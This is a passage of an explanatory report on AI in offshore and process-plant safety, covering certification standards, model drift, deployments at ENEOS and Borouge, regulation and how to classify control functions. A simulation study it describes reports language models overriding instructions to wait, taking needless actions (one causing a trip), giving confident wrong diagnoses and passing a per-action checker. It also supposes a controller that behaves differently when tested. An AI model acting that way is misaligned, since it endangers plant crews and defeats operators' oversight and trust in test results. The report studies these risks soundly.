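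Companies are meant to use Part 1 together with the existing functional safety standards, so an AI function must still meet the ordinary rules for software. Markussen and colleagues expect those rules to be very hard to meet. They add that safety functions on oil and gas installations have fairly simple logic, so the extra complexity of AI is hard to justify there. Rueß and Burton see a deeper conflict. Certification requires a correct and complete specification before operation begins, but companies often choose machine learning because nobody can specify the task completely.

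Adler and Klaes doubt that new tables of AI methods for each SIL would solve this. Such tables would need to make AI as safe as conventional software at the same level, but nobody has defined how effective the conventional methods are. Adler and Klaes instead propose an assurance case, which is a structured argument, with every assumption stated, that links a safety claim to its evidence.

If an infrared camera detects workers near a machine, for example, the argument has to include the assumption that their clothing will not hide their body heat. The plant can then restrict what they wear. Stating the assumption also lets an outside reviewer challenge it, which is harder when it has to be found in a list of completed procedures. But the reviewer still has to judge whether the whole argument is good enough, and it will omit any assumption that nobody thought of, just as Airbus's 2,000 pages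 omitted the spikes.

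## Does AI change the problem or only enlarge it?

None of the accidents described so far involved AI. People who work on AI in process plants disagree about how far the lessons from such accidents apply to AI.

Markussen and colleagues think that AI driving a process into an unsafe state will often be a special case of software doing so. A company can then use the same strategies as before, although AI may make trouble harder to notice and failure rates harder to estimate. Lootz and colleagues write that AI's safety risks differ from those of traditional industrial hazards and conventional IT, largely because nobody has much experience of how these systems fail offshore. They therefore want companies to be more cautious with them. Koelemij holds that AI changes only how a process can reach the limits of safe operation, not the limits themselves.

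These positions are less opposed than they sound, since the Norwegian regulator, Havtil, holds two of them. In a May 2025 letter to companies, Havtil wrote that its existing rules apply equally to AI because they do not prescribe a technology, and that weak knowledge and high uncertainty call for the precautionary principle. So the requirements are the same for AI, but the evidence that a system meets them is weaker.

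Engineers can respond with wider margins, more sensors and more testing if AI only makes failures more frequent or harder to see, but they need a different safeguard if AI defeats one that works against ordinary software. Which of these applies depends on the mechanism.

### Inputs outside the training range

A learned model is a formula that a computer has fitted to examples, called training data. When the plant moves into conditions unlike those examples, the model still produces an output, and it may give no sign that the output is a guess.

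Ordinary equipment can also give plausible readings outside its valid range, as the level transmitter at Texas City did after the liquid had covered it. But the transmitter's range was 1.5 metres, a figure that anyone could look up. The valid range of a learned model is much harder to describe. If a model uses ten measurements and an engineer divides each into ten bands, there are ten billion combinations, and a year of readings taken every minute can cover at most about one in 19,000 of them. A combination may be new even when each measurement looks normal by itself.

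The gap is smaller than the figure suggests, because measurements in a plant are correlated and most combinations never occur. But the data still lack many combinations that matter. Markussen and colleagues note that companies often have plenty of data from normal operation but little from faults and accidents. Some developers fill the gap with artificial data, but repeatedly training a model on the kind of output it produces can make its results converge until they are useless.

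A separate program can compare new inputs with the training data, and some models can attach a confidence level to each prediction. Both are useful, but neither is independent if it reads the same sensors as the model. A high-temperature trip with its own sensor works as well as before, so here AI enlarges a familiar problem.

### Drift and retraining

Pipes foul, catalysts age and staff modify equipment, so a model trained on last year's plant gradually becomes less accurate. Lootz and colleagues contrast this with traditional hazards, which stay fairly stable after a company has dealt with them as long as the environment does not change. The contrast depends largely on that condition, because a model that nobody retrains is also stable in an unchanging plant, and conventional instruments can also become inaccurate when the plant changes. The transmitter at Texas City, for example, still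 had its 1975 calibration for a different liquid. A learned model is more exposed mainly because it may depend on dozens of relationships between measurements, where a simple level controller depends on one or two.

Retraining fits less easily into established practice. Markussen and colleagues list models that adjust continuously to new data as one remedy for deterioration, but such a model is never quite the one engineers tested. If failure-free hours count only for unchanged software, a controller that updates itself every night can never build up more than a day of evidence.

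Conventional adaptive controllers have a milder version of this difficulty, since they usually adjust a few numbers within fixed bounds. If a model keeps learning without such bounds, approval based on tests of a fixed version no longer works as a safeguard. The company can restore that safeguard by freezing the model and treating each update as a modification that needs its own tests.

A model can also distort the data used to train its successor. If a controller holds a reactor between 79 and 81 °C all year, the year's data contain almost nothing about recovering from 95 °C. A version trained only on those data would have fewer examples of upsets to learn from than the original had. Operators lose practice for the same reason, so the controller and the crew may both get worse at handling upsets.

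In its letter, Havtil applies the ordinary maintenance rules to AI systems. It says companies should maintain the data as well as the software, monitor the system's performance, and correct failure modes and biases throughout the system's life.

### Outputs that vary between identical runs

Engineers check a software change by repeating old tests and looking for different results, which is called regression testing. Markussen and colleagues point out that this is difficult with AI systems that can give different answers to the same input. A changed answer may be a side effect of the modification or just chance.

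A trained network normally gives the same output for the same input unless its designers add randomness, as they usually do with language models. The output of a conventional program can vary too, for instance when two tasks finish in a different order, but engineers generally treat that as a defect.

When a model's responses vary between runs, engineers have to test it more times. Suppose it responds dangerously to a particular situation in 2% of runs. A single test will miss this 98% of the time, and engineers need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. If a modification doubles the rate to 4%, they need roughly 1,100 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. They can do that many runs on a fast simulator but not on real equipment.

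Designers can often make the output repeatable by fixing the random numbers. This makes regression testing easier but doesn't make the model safer, because a slightly different sensor reading may still produce a different answer. Simple regression testing is therefore inadequate for AI. Statistical testing can replace it but takes more work.

### Optimisers that run close to limits

Companies have used conventional software for decades to run plants near their limits, where production is often most profitable. Running near those limits is dangerous because it leaves a smaller margin.

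Suppose a steadier controller halves the variation in a vessel's pressure, and the company moves the normal pressure from 6 bar below the trip to 3 bar below it. The trip need not act more often in ordinary operation. But if the controller fails and the pressure rises by 1 bar a minute, the crew has three minutes before it reaches the trip instead of six. The result is the same whether the controller was a neural network or a well-tuned conventional loop.

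A learned optimiser may find combinations of settings that no engineer would have tried, which is Koelemij's point about routes. This makes the limits on combinations of setpoints described earlier more important, but a conventional optimiser needs them too.

### Advice that people act on

Wrong numbers on a screen could always mislead operators, but a language model can also produce convincing arguments that its wrong numbers are right. The same model then causes the fault and weakens the operator's check on it, much like a common-cause failure that affects both a control function and the person supervising it.

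This comes closer to a difference in kind than model drift does, because ordinary control software does not produce arguments for its outputs. It is still unclear how much this matters in a control room. DNV, the assurance company that employs Markussen and colleagues, considers it serious. According to Offshore Source's *Offshore Energy Industry Urged to Prioritize Safety in the Era of AI*, DNV ranked unpredictable interactions between people and AI above cyberattacks and equipment failures as a threat to offshore safety. The article adds that AI often enters companies when individuals start using tools on their own. An engineer who asks a chatbot to interpret a test result may bring AI into a safety decision without any project to assess it.

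Advice about maintenance takes effect more slowly. In the earlier example of a valve that sometimes seizes, the valve was out of action 1% of the time with yearly testing. If an AI system advises testing every three years, that rises to 3%, and the risk reduction factor falls from 100 to about 33. The figure stays at 1% if the AI also promptly detects two-thirds of the seizures that occur between tests. A company that wants the longer interval should have to show that the AI can do this.

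Conventional condition monitoring or a spreadsheet can lead to the same mistake, but AI can make it on a larger scale. Lootz and colleagues quote the head of a major operating company on the Norwegian continental shelf, who wanted AI to monitor safety barriers and said that one agent could handle "thousands of such logics automatically". When one model sets the test intervals for two barriers, both depend on the same judgement even if they have no physical connection. If two independent barriers were each out of action 1% of the time and the model wrongly triples their test intervals, the chance that both are unavailable rises from one in 10,000 to nine in 10,000.

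### Control code written by AI

Aircraft and car manufacturers have generated safety-critical code automatically for decades. A conventional generator translates a precise model into code by fixed rules, so engineers can study the generator and decide how far to trust it. An AI system that works from a written request may misinterpret it, and may produce different code when given the same request again.

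The finished code, however, is ordinary software. It does not drift or learn, and engineers can inspect and test it. Markussen and colleagues therefore suggest that offshore suppliers give it the same checks as handwritten code.

They worry that those checks are often weak for ordinary control functions, and weaker still for advisory systems. There is also no established way to qualify an AI coding tool for software that has no safety integrity level to meet, so AI-written code may end up in a grey-area function after only these weak checks.

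AI can also write the tests. Markussen and colleagues expect this to allow more extensive testing, but they fear that suppliers will rely on the tools too much and let human checks weaken. Suppose the specification says that a valve must open when pressure is lost, and the AI reads this as "must close". If it writes both the code and the tests from that misreading, the code will pass all of them. A person or a separate tool would have to derive at least some tests directly from the hazard analysis. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that even a separate author will sometimes make the same mistake.

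AI-written procedures need similar care, because an operator's response to an alarm may depend on one. In both cases AI changes the number of mistakes and how quickly they appear, but not the methods for catching them.

### What plants are running in 2026

The longest-running example with published details is a distillation column at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. It purifies butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. Conventional controllers had not managed this well.

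The automation company Yokogawa supplied a controller based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the best score. It learned on a simulator built from plant data. Operators then reviewed its recommendations for six months and manually entered the ones they accepted. In early 2022 it controlled the valves directly for 35 days (840 hours), and Yokogawa (2022) announced the trial as a success. Yokogawa (2023) reported that ENEOS formally adopted the system after almost a year of field testing.

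Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* describes a talk by an ENEOS manager, who said the reinforcement-learning controller had been in routine use for more than four years by 2026. He reported no problems related to the model and said steam use was about 40% lower than under manual control. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* adds that the controller keeps the level within 5% of its target.

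These figures come from the supplier and its customer, and Yokogawa sponsored the Control Global article. Even if the figures are accurate, four years without a dangerous failure only support a claim, with 95% confidence, that the rate is no more than one every 16 months. Engineers also installed a new version of the model in April 2022, so the 35-day trial does not count towards the new version's record.

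Besides relying on the record, ENEOS kept the alarms, interlocks and other safety systems, put rule-based limits on what the AI could do, and let operators switch it off. The manager said that the model "was never the only safety barrier". The column is therefore good evidence that a learned controller can run for years behind conventional protection, but poor evidence about the grey area, because a level is easy to measure independently.

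One protection, the operators' ability to switch the AI off, may weaken with time, because they would then have to adjust the valves themselves, and after four years some of them may have had little practice. Plant staff told Yokogawa that the AI sometimes moves the valves in ways people would never think of, and that a person cannot operate both valves at once. During the 35-day trial, several operators phoned a manager to ask whether they could stop the AI. Staff later described its reliability as 100%, and Bainbridge's argument is a reason to worry about that kind of confidence.

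Honeywell's system at the Borouge petrochemical complex in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi, is at a much earlier stage. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes a live proof of concept in which AI makes recommendations and some automated decisions. Honeywell's head of process automation said it "brings autonomous control rooms into production", but Borouge planned further work to demonstrate the technology and assess whether to extend it. The benefits the companies list are mostly potential.

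The Borouge project is nevertheless more relevant to the grey area than the distillation column, because its AI is supposed to deal with abnormal situations, where companies have counted on the operator as a barrier. Honeywell also expects the system to widen each operator's responsibilities and help less experienced people run plants. If it does, Borouge should reassess how much risk reduction it credits to those operators.

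World Oil's *Aker BP expands deployment of AI-powered drilling surveillance technology* (2026) reports that the oil company Aker BP is expanding its use of an AI system on the Norwegian shelf. The system monitors drilling through cameras for signs of an unstable well, but does not control the drilling. Because it brings its own cameras, it may give the crew a new source of independent information.

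Equinor's use of Novos, a system that automates drilling tasks, shows that the approval problem does not depend on AI. Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* reports that Equinor extended Novos to additional facilities while still rating it as "ready for first use". Havtil called this a serious breach because the company had not shown through qualification that the system could meet the requirements, an objection that would apply to any kind of software. Havtil gave Equinor until 1 June 2026 to comply.

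### Reasoning models in charge of a simulated plant

Successful deployments reveal little about what an AI system does when a plant is in trouble. *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (Alhazmi, August 2026) tested this by giving supervisory control of the Tennessee Eastman process, the simulated chemical plant described earlier, to language models that reason through a problem before answering.

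Each model supervised ordinary control loops, which moved the valves, and could not move valves itself. It received a summary of the plant's condition whenever a new alarm sounded and every two hours otherwise, and made at most 12 decisions in 48 hours. Each time, it chose one action and one diagnosis from a list of 12. It could change any of nine setpoints within limits, switch on control loops that engineers had already designed, run one of four approved procedures, shut the plant down or do nothing. A checking program rejected actions outside the permitted limits. For setpoint changes and new loops, it also simulated the next six hours with and without the action.

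Alhazmi ran 13 scenarios three times each, with different measurement noise each time. In five scenarios the plant would recover by itself, so the right action was to wait. Another five led to a high-pressure trip unless something intervened, and the other three involved a change of product that the basic loops could not follow. He compared the models with the basic loops alone, with a full conventional control system, and with a simple script of nine rules that had the same information and powers as the models.

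| Supervisor | Trips in 39 runs | Needless interventions in 15 runs | Final diagnosis correct | Average production (m³) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loops only | 15 | 0 | – | 754 |
| Full conventional control | 0 | 0 | – | 1,123 |
| Nine-rule script | 0 | 4 | 8% | 961 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, high effort | 0 | 9 | 67% | 999 |
| Claude Sonnet-5, low effort | 1 | 7 | 69% | 987 |
| GLM-5.2 | 2 | 12 | 38% | 1,001 |
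| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0 | 12 | 64% | 1,058 |

The models prevented nearly all the trips that the basic loops allowed, and they were far better than the script at finding causes. But full conventional control prevented every trip, never intervened needlessly and produced about 12% more than the main model, Sonnet-5 at high effort. Engineers had tuned the conventional control for this plant, which helped. It also ran slightly closer to the pressure limit than Sonnet-5 did, so AI does not always leave a smaller margin.

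The four model configurations intervened in 40 of the 60 runs where they should have waited, although they had been told to show restraint and given an exact forecast of what would happen if they did nothing. Most of these interventions were harmless, but one caused a trip. GLM-5.2 diagnosed a compound fault while the pressure was still near normal, then took five actions in under six hours. Together, these actions set off a slow oscillation that drained the stripper, a vessel that purifies the product, and an interlock then stopped the plant.

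The other two trips also involved the stripper's level. Sonnet-5 at low effort mistook a feed problem for a sticking valve and acted on the wrong controls first. In another run, GLM-5.2 found the right cause, then abandoned it half an hour later in favour of a loss of feed that had not happened. Even with Sonnet-5 at high effort, the first diagnosis was correct in only 10 of 39 runs, so an operator who read a confident first explanation would often have been misled. The model reached a correct diagnosis and kept it in only 22 runs.

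Every action that led to these trips had passed the checking program. The program tested each action separately, over the next six hours only, while the harm built up over several actions and longer periods. The paper reports in one passage that the program rejected nothing before any of the three trips, but in another that it vetoed two actions during the run with the low-effort trip. Removing the program made no difference to whether the main model kept the plant running, so the study gives little reason to count such a check as a strong barrier. The check was also not independent, because it used the same simulator as the model it was checking.

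These failures fit Koelemij's description well. The level at which the stripper had to stop did not change, and the interlock worked without any information about the model's reasoning. The route to that level did change, and was a series of moves that were each acceptable on their own. A person could make the same mistake, and the nine-rule script also intervened when it should have waited. These failures affect risk by placing more demands on the interlock, which means a higher *f* in the formula given earlier.

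In one scenario, the main model did nothing in all three runs and left the product 13.6 percentage points off target. The summary listed the target and measured product compositions but not the difference between them. After Alhazmi added the difference, the error fell to 0.2 points. Conventional displays can make a problem hard for a person to see in much the same way, as the separate flow readings did at Texas City.

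The study has large gaps for this question. It included no human operators for comparison and no faulty sensors, although wrong measurements are central to the problem of independent detection. The simulator held the exact state of the plant and the disturbance affecting it, information that no real plant can provide. Even if the 39 runs without a trip were fully independent, they would rule out only a trip rate above about 7%. Newer models may intervene less readily, but an enforced restriction may remove much of the benefit. In a small pilot, DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran the plant without handing over to an operator 100% of the time, but only 41% of the time under a cautious rule against unnecessary intervention.

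### Why the absence of incident reports is not evidence of safety

Real incidents would be better evidence than simulations, but Havtil had received no reports of AI incidents in 2025, and there were no criteria for reporting them.

The absence of reports is weak evidence that AI has caused no incidents. If AI contributed to 20 incidents in a year and companies had a 5% chance of recognising and reporting each one, there would still be a 36% chance of no reports. Without criteria, the true chance of a report could be close to zero, and the regulator would then receive no reports whether AI had caused no incidents or many.

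AI may also be one cause among several. If a bad recommendation leads to a gas leak, the company will probably report the leak and not the recommendation. An investigator can find the connection only by looking for it, and only if the company kept a record of the recommendation and the version of the model that produced it. As with ships holding their position, a count of incidents does not give a rate unless companies also record how long the systems ran or how many decisions they influenced.

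Some employees may not report the problems they see. *Mange ansatte i olje- og havindustri syns det er krevende å si* (2026), a union representative's opinion piece in Tu.no, cites a joint working group's report on the Norwegian offshore industries. About a quarter of employees at onshore plants and nearly a third of those offshore reported difficulties with speaking up about health, safety and the environment. She interprets this as pressure not to report incidents, which goes somewhat further than the figures support. The figures do not concern AI specifically, but someone who hesitates to report a gas leak is unlikely to report odd advice from an AI system.

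The gap is striking because the Norwegian industry has learned so much from reports of other incidents. Lootz and colleagues describe how companies and the regulator investigate near misses, look for patterns across them, and change procedures, maintenance and training in response. They think this has contributed significantly to the long-term improvement in major-accident indicators. Companies and the regulator cannot learn from AI incidents in this way until somebody recognises them as AI incidents.

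There was no clear sign of a change in the first half of 2026. In a February talk, *Kunstig Intelligens (KI)*, Lootz (2026) still presented the technology-neutral rules and the letter on AI as the basis of the regulator's approach. Havtil's director said that AI would remain relevant as a risk factor during the year (Havtil, 2026). None of the ten latest items on the Havtil news page in May announced reporting criteria, though the regulator could have introduced them elsewhere. One of those items reported that safety on the Norwegian shelf was stable and high in 2025, but that result covers only the hazards the survey measures and does not settle the question about AI.

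### Findings that would show a difference in kind

The most direct test would run a learned controller and a conventional one on the same simulated process, with the same independent trips and the same faults, including false sensor readings. If the trips detected 99% of the unsafe states caused by the conventional controller but only 90% of those caused by the learned one, they could reduce the risk by at most a factor of 100 for the conventional controller and 10 for the learned one. If the trips detected about the same share for both, Markussen and colleagues' view would hold for that process, however strange the learned controller's mistakes looked.

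To test written advice, experimenters could give experienced crews the same wrong recommendation as a bare number or with a fluent explanation. If crews rejected the number 80% of the time but the explained version only 40% of the time, the explanation would cut their risk reduction factor from 5 to about 1.7. A company would then have to treat the explanation as a hazard, which it has never had to do with a pressure gauge.

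Failures that spread between unrelated functions would be another sign. Identical controllers have always shared faults, and engineers know to look for them. But a company might use the same underlying AI model to plan maintenance, advise operators and write control code, perhaps through three suppliers. If these functions failed together after an update, ordinary drawings of equipment and wiring would not show that they shared a model.

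A system that behaves differently when it detects a test would be the hardest to handle, because it would undermine the evidence from every trial. The conventional software in Volkswagen's diesel cars did this during emissions tests, but people had deliberately programmed it to. If a learned controller acquired such behaviour without anyone intending it, good results in the simulator would no longer be reliable evidence of how it would behave in the plant. Engineers could look for this behaviour by comparing the controller's actions in trials with its actions under matching conditions in normal operation.

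A useful comparison of incident rates would require companies to log dangerous failures and operating hours for AI functions and for conventional functions that do similar work, using the same definition of dangerous failure for both. A higher rate for AI would show that it enlarges the problem. The records would show that AI changes the problem only if they included AI failures that got past barriers that had reliably stopped failures of conventional functions.

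## When should a control function be treated as a safety function?

Collecting the incident records needed to compare AI with conventional software will take years. Meanwhile, companies have to decide which functions need strict development, and they mostly decide by category.

### Two sets of development rules

Classification matters because standards such as IEC 61508 govern how a supplier develops a safety function, while the supplier of a control function largely chooses its own hardware, operating system and methods. Markussen and colleagues sort the programmable systems that can contribute to a major accident into five types. Types further from the safety system are subject to fewer or less strict standards.

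| Type of system | What it does | Standards |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Detects danger and brings the process to a safe state | IEC 61508, IEC 61511 and others, with strict rules for software |
| Control and monitoring | Runs the process | Norwegian NORSOK standards and ISO 10418 |
| Condition monitoring | Looks for wear and developing faults | A DNV recommended practice and ISO 13374 |
| Advisory | Suggests what operators should do | Few |
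| Planning | Schedules operations and maintenance | Few |

These categories describe a system's function, not the harm it can cause, so a controller or an advisory program can become critical without changing category.

Somebody has to notice the change, but the people who work most closely with the software may not know what to look for. Havtil reports that many developers from other industries know little about barrier management or the requirements for qualifying new technology.

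### How MCAS outgrew its safety rating

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how a function's classification can become outdated, even in an industry that rates every function by the harm its failure could cause. Its engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up when the wing met the air at a steep angle. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down.

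Boeing first designed MCAS for steep turns at high speed, which airline pilots almost never fly. The software acted only if readings of both the aircraft's angle and the forces on it were high, and it could move the tail by at most about 0.6 degrees. In 2016, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, where it was also needed, removed the force condition, and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. A false reading from one angle sensor was now enough to activate it.

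Boeing rated an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below "catastrophic". Under US guidance, a major failure may occur up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. A catastrophic one may occur no more than about once in a billion, and no single fault may cause it. Once in 100,000 hours is also the lowest failure rate that IEC lets an analyst assume for an ordinary control loop.

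The rating was based on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and correct the movement. Indonesia's accident investigators concluded in their 2019 final report on Lion Air flight 610 that this assumption followed industry guidelines but was wrong, and that it had made a single sensor seem acceptable. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the tail movement but not the other warnings a failed sensor would set off. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had judged the result catastrophic.

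The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) also had outdated information. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had presented MCAS as a modification of an existing trim system. Some FAA flight-test staff knew about the higher limit, but key certification engineers said they did not.

On 29 October 2018, the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. The false reading caused MCAS, an automated flight control function, to push the nose down repeatedly. The captain countered it more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed, killing all 189 people on board. Another false reading activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, and 157 people died.

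The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation separately, so it gave less protection than it seemed to. MCAS could move the tail again five seconds after the pilots corrected it. The aircraft also had a second angle sensor on the other side, which could have provided an independent check. The software did not compare the two sensors, and the rating gave Boeing no strong reason to add a comparison.

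### Where aircraft and plants differ

Companies approve offshore control functions on the assumption that a barrier will deal with their failures, so a function may have no severity rating that could become outdated.

Many plants also have the advantage that they can shut down when two sensors disagree. The 737 MAX could not do that in flight, although it could fly safely without MCAS in most conditions. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew had the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. The Ethiopian Airlines crew also switched it off, but then could not move the tail by hand. Plants can have the same weakness if they rely on a manual control that nobody has tried under the conditions a failure would produce.

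An aircraft design error can affect hundreds of identical machines. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents came less than five months apart and led regulators around the world to ground the fleet. A one-off drilling controller may have a similar error for years without anyone noticing, and other companies would learn less about their own equipment from its failure.

### What Havtil's memorandum adds

Norwegian rules set their strictest technical requirements for particular systems, such as emergency shutdown and process safety. The memorandum Havtil sent to companies in May 2025, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)*, does not change which systems these are. The existing requirements for reliability, integrity and independence still apply when a company uses AI in a barrier, and a system that already has to be independent must remain so if the company adds AI to it.

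The memorandum quotes the rule that control and monitoring systems must raise alarms about faults significant for safety. Its advice on applying this rule to AI concerns protection against cyberattacks. It does not mention control functions whose failures would raise no alarm, or say when such functions should meet the standards for safety functions.

Other duties in the memorandum do apply to these functions. Companies must test new technology under failure and accident conditions as well as normal ones. People must at all times be able to supervise AI systems that matter for safety, and there must be enough staff to do so. If a company does not know enough about the effects of a solution, it must choose one that reduces the uncertainty. Havtil could reasonably use this last duty to object to a critical controller that nobody can check, whatever its category.

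However, these duties leave much to judgement. Havtil says that during audits it often meets decision makers who are not very familiar with how AI is regulated. In *Artificial intelligence is also a risk factor*, Havtil acknowledges that the regulations may lack references to useful industry standards for AI. Companies normally satisfy Norwegian rules by following the standards that the guidelines recommend, so without such a standard each company has to make its own case that it complies.

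### IEC standards draw the line by what a company claims

Under the IEC standards, a control function in effect becomes a safety function when a company claims that its failure rate is below the planning limit for ordinary control systems.

This rule is sensible if the rest of the analysis is right. If no barrier can detect a controller's failures, the calculated accident rate will be too high, and the company will have to add protection or develop the controller to a safety integrity level. But if the analyst counts the operator as a barrier when the operator could not recognise the failure, the calculation may meet its target, and the controller would then remain an ordinary one under the standards.

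The line between control functions and safety functions could change when IEC revises its standards. The first revision will be a new edition of IEC 61508, the general standard, which is due in early 2027 and will replace the 2010 edition. But the process industry has its own standard, IEC 61511, so a change to IEC 61508 would not automatically change what process companies have to do.

### The EU's "safety component"

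The EU AI Act imposes requirements for risk management, data, documentation and testing on "high-risk" AI systems. These include AI systems used as safety components in the supply of gas, water, heating or electricity, or in certain other infrastructure. As adopted in 2024, the Act defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

The second part of this definition is broader than the petroleum industry's usual meaning of a safety system. Markussen and colleagues therefore read the Act as covering AI systems whose failure could interrupt gas deliveries, because losing gas can endanger the people who depend on it. Norwegian petroleum rules set no strict requirements for systems needed only to keep production running. On their reading, the controller of a gas-export compressor could therefore face stricter rules under EU law than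 under Norwegian safety law. A drilling controller whose failure could kill the crew might fall outside the gas-supply entry, because it does not manage the supply.

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the definition. A component now fulfils a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems used solely for non-safety aspects of tasks such as performance optimisation or automation do not qualify. But under the regulation's next paragraph, systems whose failure would endanger health and safety still qualify. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, likewise describes a narrower definition that still covers dangerous failures.

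An optimiser that keeps a process close to a dangerous limit can therefore still be a safety component, even if its supplier markets it only as a way to save energy. The amendment's stated aim is to narrow the definition, but it weakens DNV's interpretation less than that aim might suggest.

Draft guidelines that the European Commission issued before the final amendment suggest the opposite. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, they require a safety component to protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure directly. The authorities must also have designated the company using it as a critical entity. In the draft, the Commission accepts that errors in a system that forecasts electricity grid imbalances could disrupt supply, but it does not treat the system as high-risk because it sees no direct link to harm. The same reasoning would exclude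 many systems that could interrupt gas deliveries.

The draft examples are also hard to apply consistently. An AI system is high-risk if it detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions about critical functions such as shutdown, but not if it detects them for an operator to check. In a control room, the same program could fit both descriptions. The gas pipeline example has a clearer basis. The Commission excludes maintenance prediction for pipelines partly because existing safety systems keep working independently.

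The amendment also postponed the requirements. Those for infrastructure now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. If a type and model was lawfully on the market before the relevant date, suppliers can keep selling it without meeting the new requirements, as long as they do not significantly change its design. This gives suppliers a reason to launch a controller early and then avoid improving it.

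Machinery now follows a separate route, under which the Commission must write equivalent requirements for high-risk AI into the EU's Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. KAN, a German body that deals with occupational safety standards, reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI* that this change was contentious for a long time. An offshore company may therefore need one set of AI requirements for a machine and another for the gas supply it serves.

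### Two rule sets on one filling line

Chemical companies have found that overlapping safety rules can lead to duplicate equipment. *Integrating Machinery Safety Functions into Functional Safety for Process Industry* (Schmitt-Pauksztat, Hablawetz and colleagues, 2025) describes a filling line that heats a product to keep it fluid. The machine's manufacturer had fitted overheating protection under ISO 13849, a machinery standard. The plant then added a second system under IEC 61511, with separate instruments responding to the same heat, because overheating could also make the product decompose.

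Employees of companies including Bayer, BASF and Dow write that the duplicate system raised costs without necessarily improving safety, and could confuse maintenance staff. A second system can help if the first fails, but nobody had chosen the duplication here for that reason. It arose because two committees wrote rules for different kinds of accident. Machinery standards mainly address frequent accidents with moderate harm, and process standards address rare accidents with severe harm.

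Schmitt-Pauksztat and colleagues would prefer to accept either system if it reduces the risk enough. They treat SIL 2 under the process standard as equivalent to SIL 2 or performance level d under the machinery standards. The company must still follow the test procedures of the standard it chose, and cannot combine the better rating from one with the longer test interval from the other.

They also show how to combine parts from both. Suppose the sensor has a probability of failure on demand of 0.003, the logic 0.001, and the machine's own shut-off device a dangerous failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁷ an hour. If staff test the device once a year, its probability of failure on demand, calculated as for the seized valve earlier, is

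4 × 10⁻⁷ × 8,760 ÷ 2 = 0.00175

The total is 0.00575, which falls within SIL 2 and gives a risk reduction factor of about 174. If staff tested the device only every five years, its figure would rise to 0.00876 and the total to 0.01276, which is SIL 1. The authors admit that treating the machinery figure this way may not be entirely correct academically, but they consider it workable.

In this case everyone agreed that the protection was a safety function, and the only doubt was which rulebook applied. A new category for critical control functions would create another boundary where this doubt could arise. The paper's more useful lesson is that companies should settle the classification before they buy a machine. It observes that process safety staff usually get involved after the machine has been installed.

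### Four places to draw the line

One option is to classify a function by the worst consequence if nobody detects its failure. This puts the effort where the potential harm is greatest and does not require estimating how often software will fail. Assuming that someone will catch the failure can make the rating too low, as happened with the 737 MAX, where Boeing also classified by consequence but assumed that pilots would correct the fault.

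Applied strictly, though, this test would cover almost every important control loop in a plant full of flammable gas. The pressure loop described earlier could burst its vessel if nothing intervened, but the vessel has a separate shutdown and a relief valve to prevent that.

Classifying functions by whether their errors can be independently detected avoids this problem. Under this test, a drilling controller whose errors show up in no separate measurement is treated as a safety function, and the pressure loop is not. The test also gives companies a reason to add sensors, because a function with good independent detection would be exempt from the stricter rules.

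It is hard to decide how much detection is enough. If an ordinary controller fails dangerously once every 10 years on average and the company tolerates one accident in 1,000 years, the independent layer must detect at least 99% of the unsafe states, even if the layer itself never fails. If the company tolerates only one accident in 100,000 years and there is no other protection, the layer must detect at least 99.99%. Showing that with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 random trials without a miss.

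A third option is to judge the function by its authority, meaning what it can change, how far, how fast and how often. Engineers can read these limits from the design before anything goes wrong. A rule requiring a new review whenever authority increased would have triggered one for the change from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without anyone having to predict how pilots would react. Koelemij's argument that an AI system's risk depends on what it may change supports this approach.

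A function's authority is easy to understate. MCAS could repeat its movement, and an optimiser can combine several small changes that are each harmless alone. An advisory system has no formal authority, but people may do whatever it recommends.

The last option keeps the present distinction between control and safety functions and requires more barriers. The best argument for it is that adding a separate trip improves safety, while merely reclassifying a controller does not, and offshore companies already know how to build such trips. The option fails only where no barrier can detect the danger in time, which is the case that raised the question of treating control functions as safety functions.

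The table applies the four options to functions from earlier examples and shows whether each would treat the function as a safety function.

| Function | Worst consequence | Lack of independent detection | Authority | Present line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure loop with a separate shutdown | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Drilling-pressure controller with no independent check | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
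| AI that advises when to test shutdown valves | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Optimiser whose setpoint limits keep the trip effective | No | No | No | No |

The case for reclassification is strongest for the drilling controller, which would count as a safety function under every test except the present line. For the pressure loop, the detection test gives the most sensible answer. The maintenance adviser shows why authority cannot be the only test, but instead of developing it to a safety integrity level, a company might do better to require that people approve longer test intervals.

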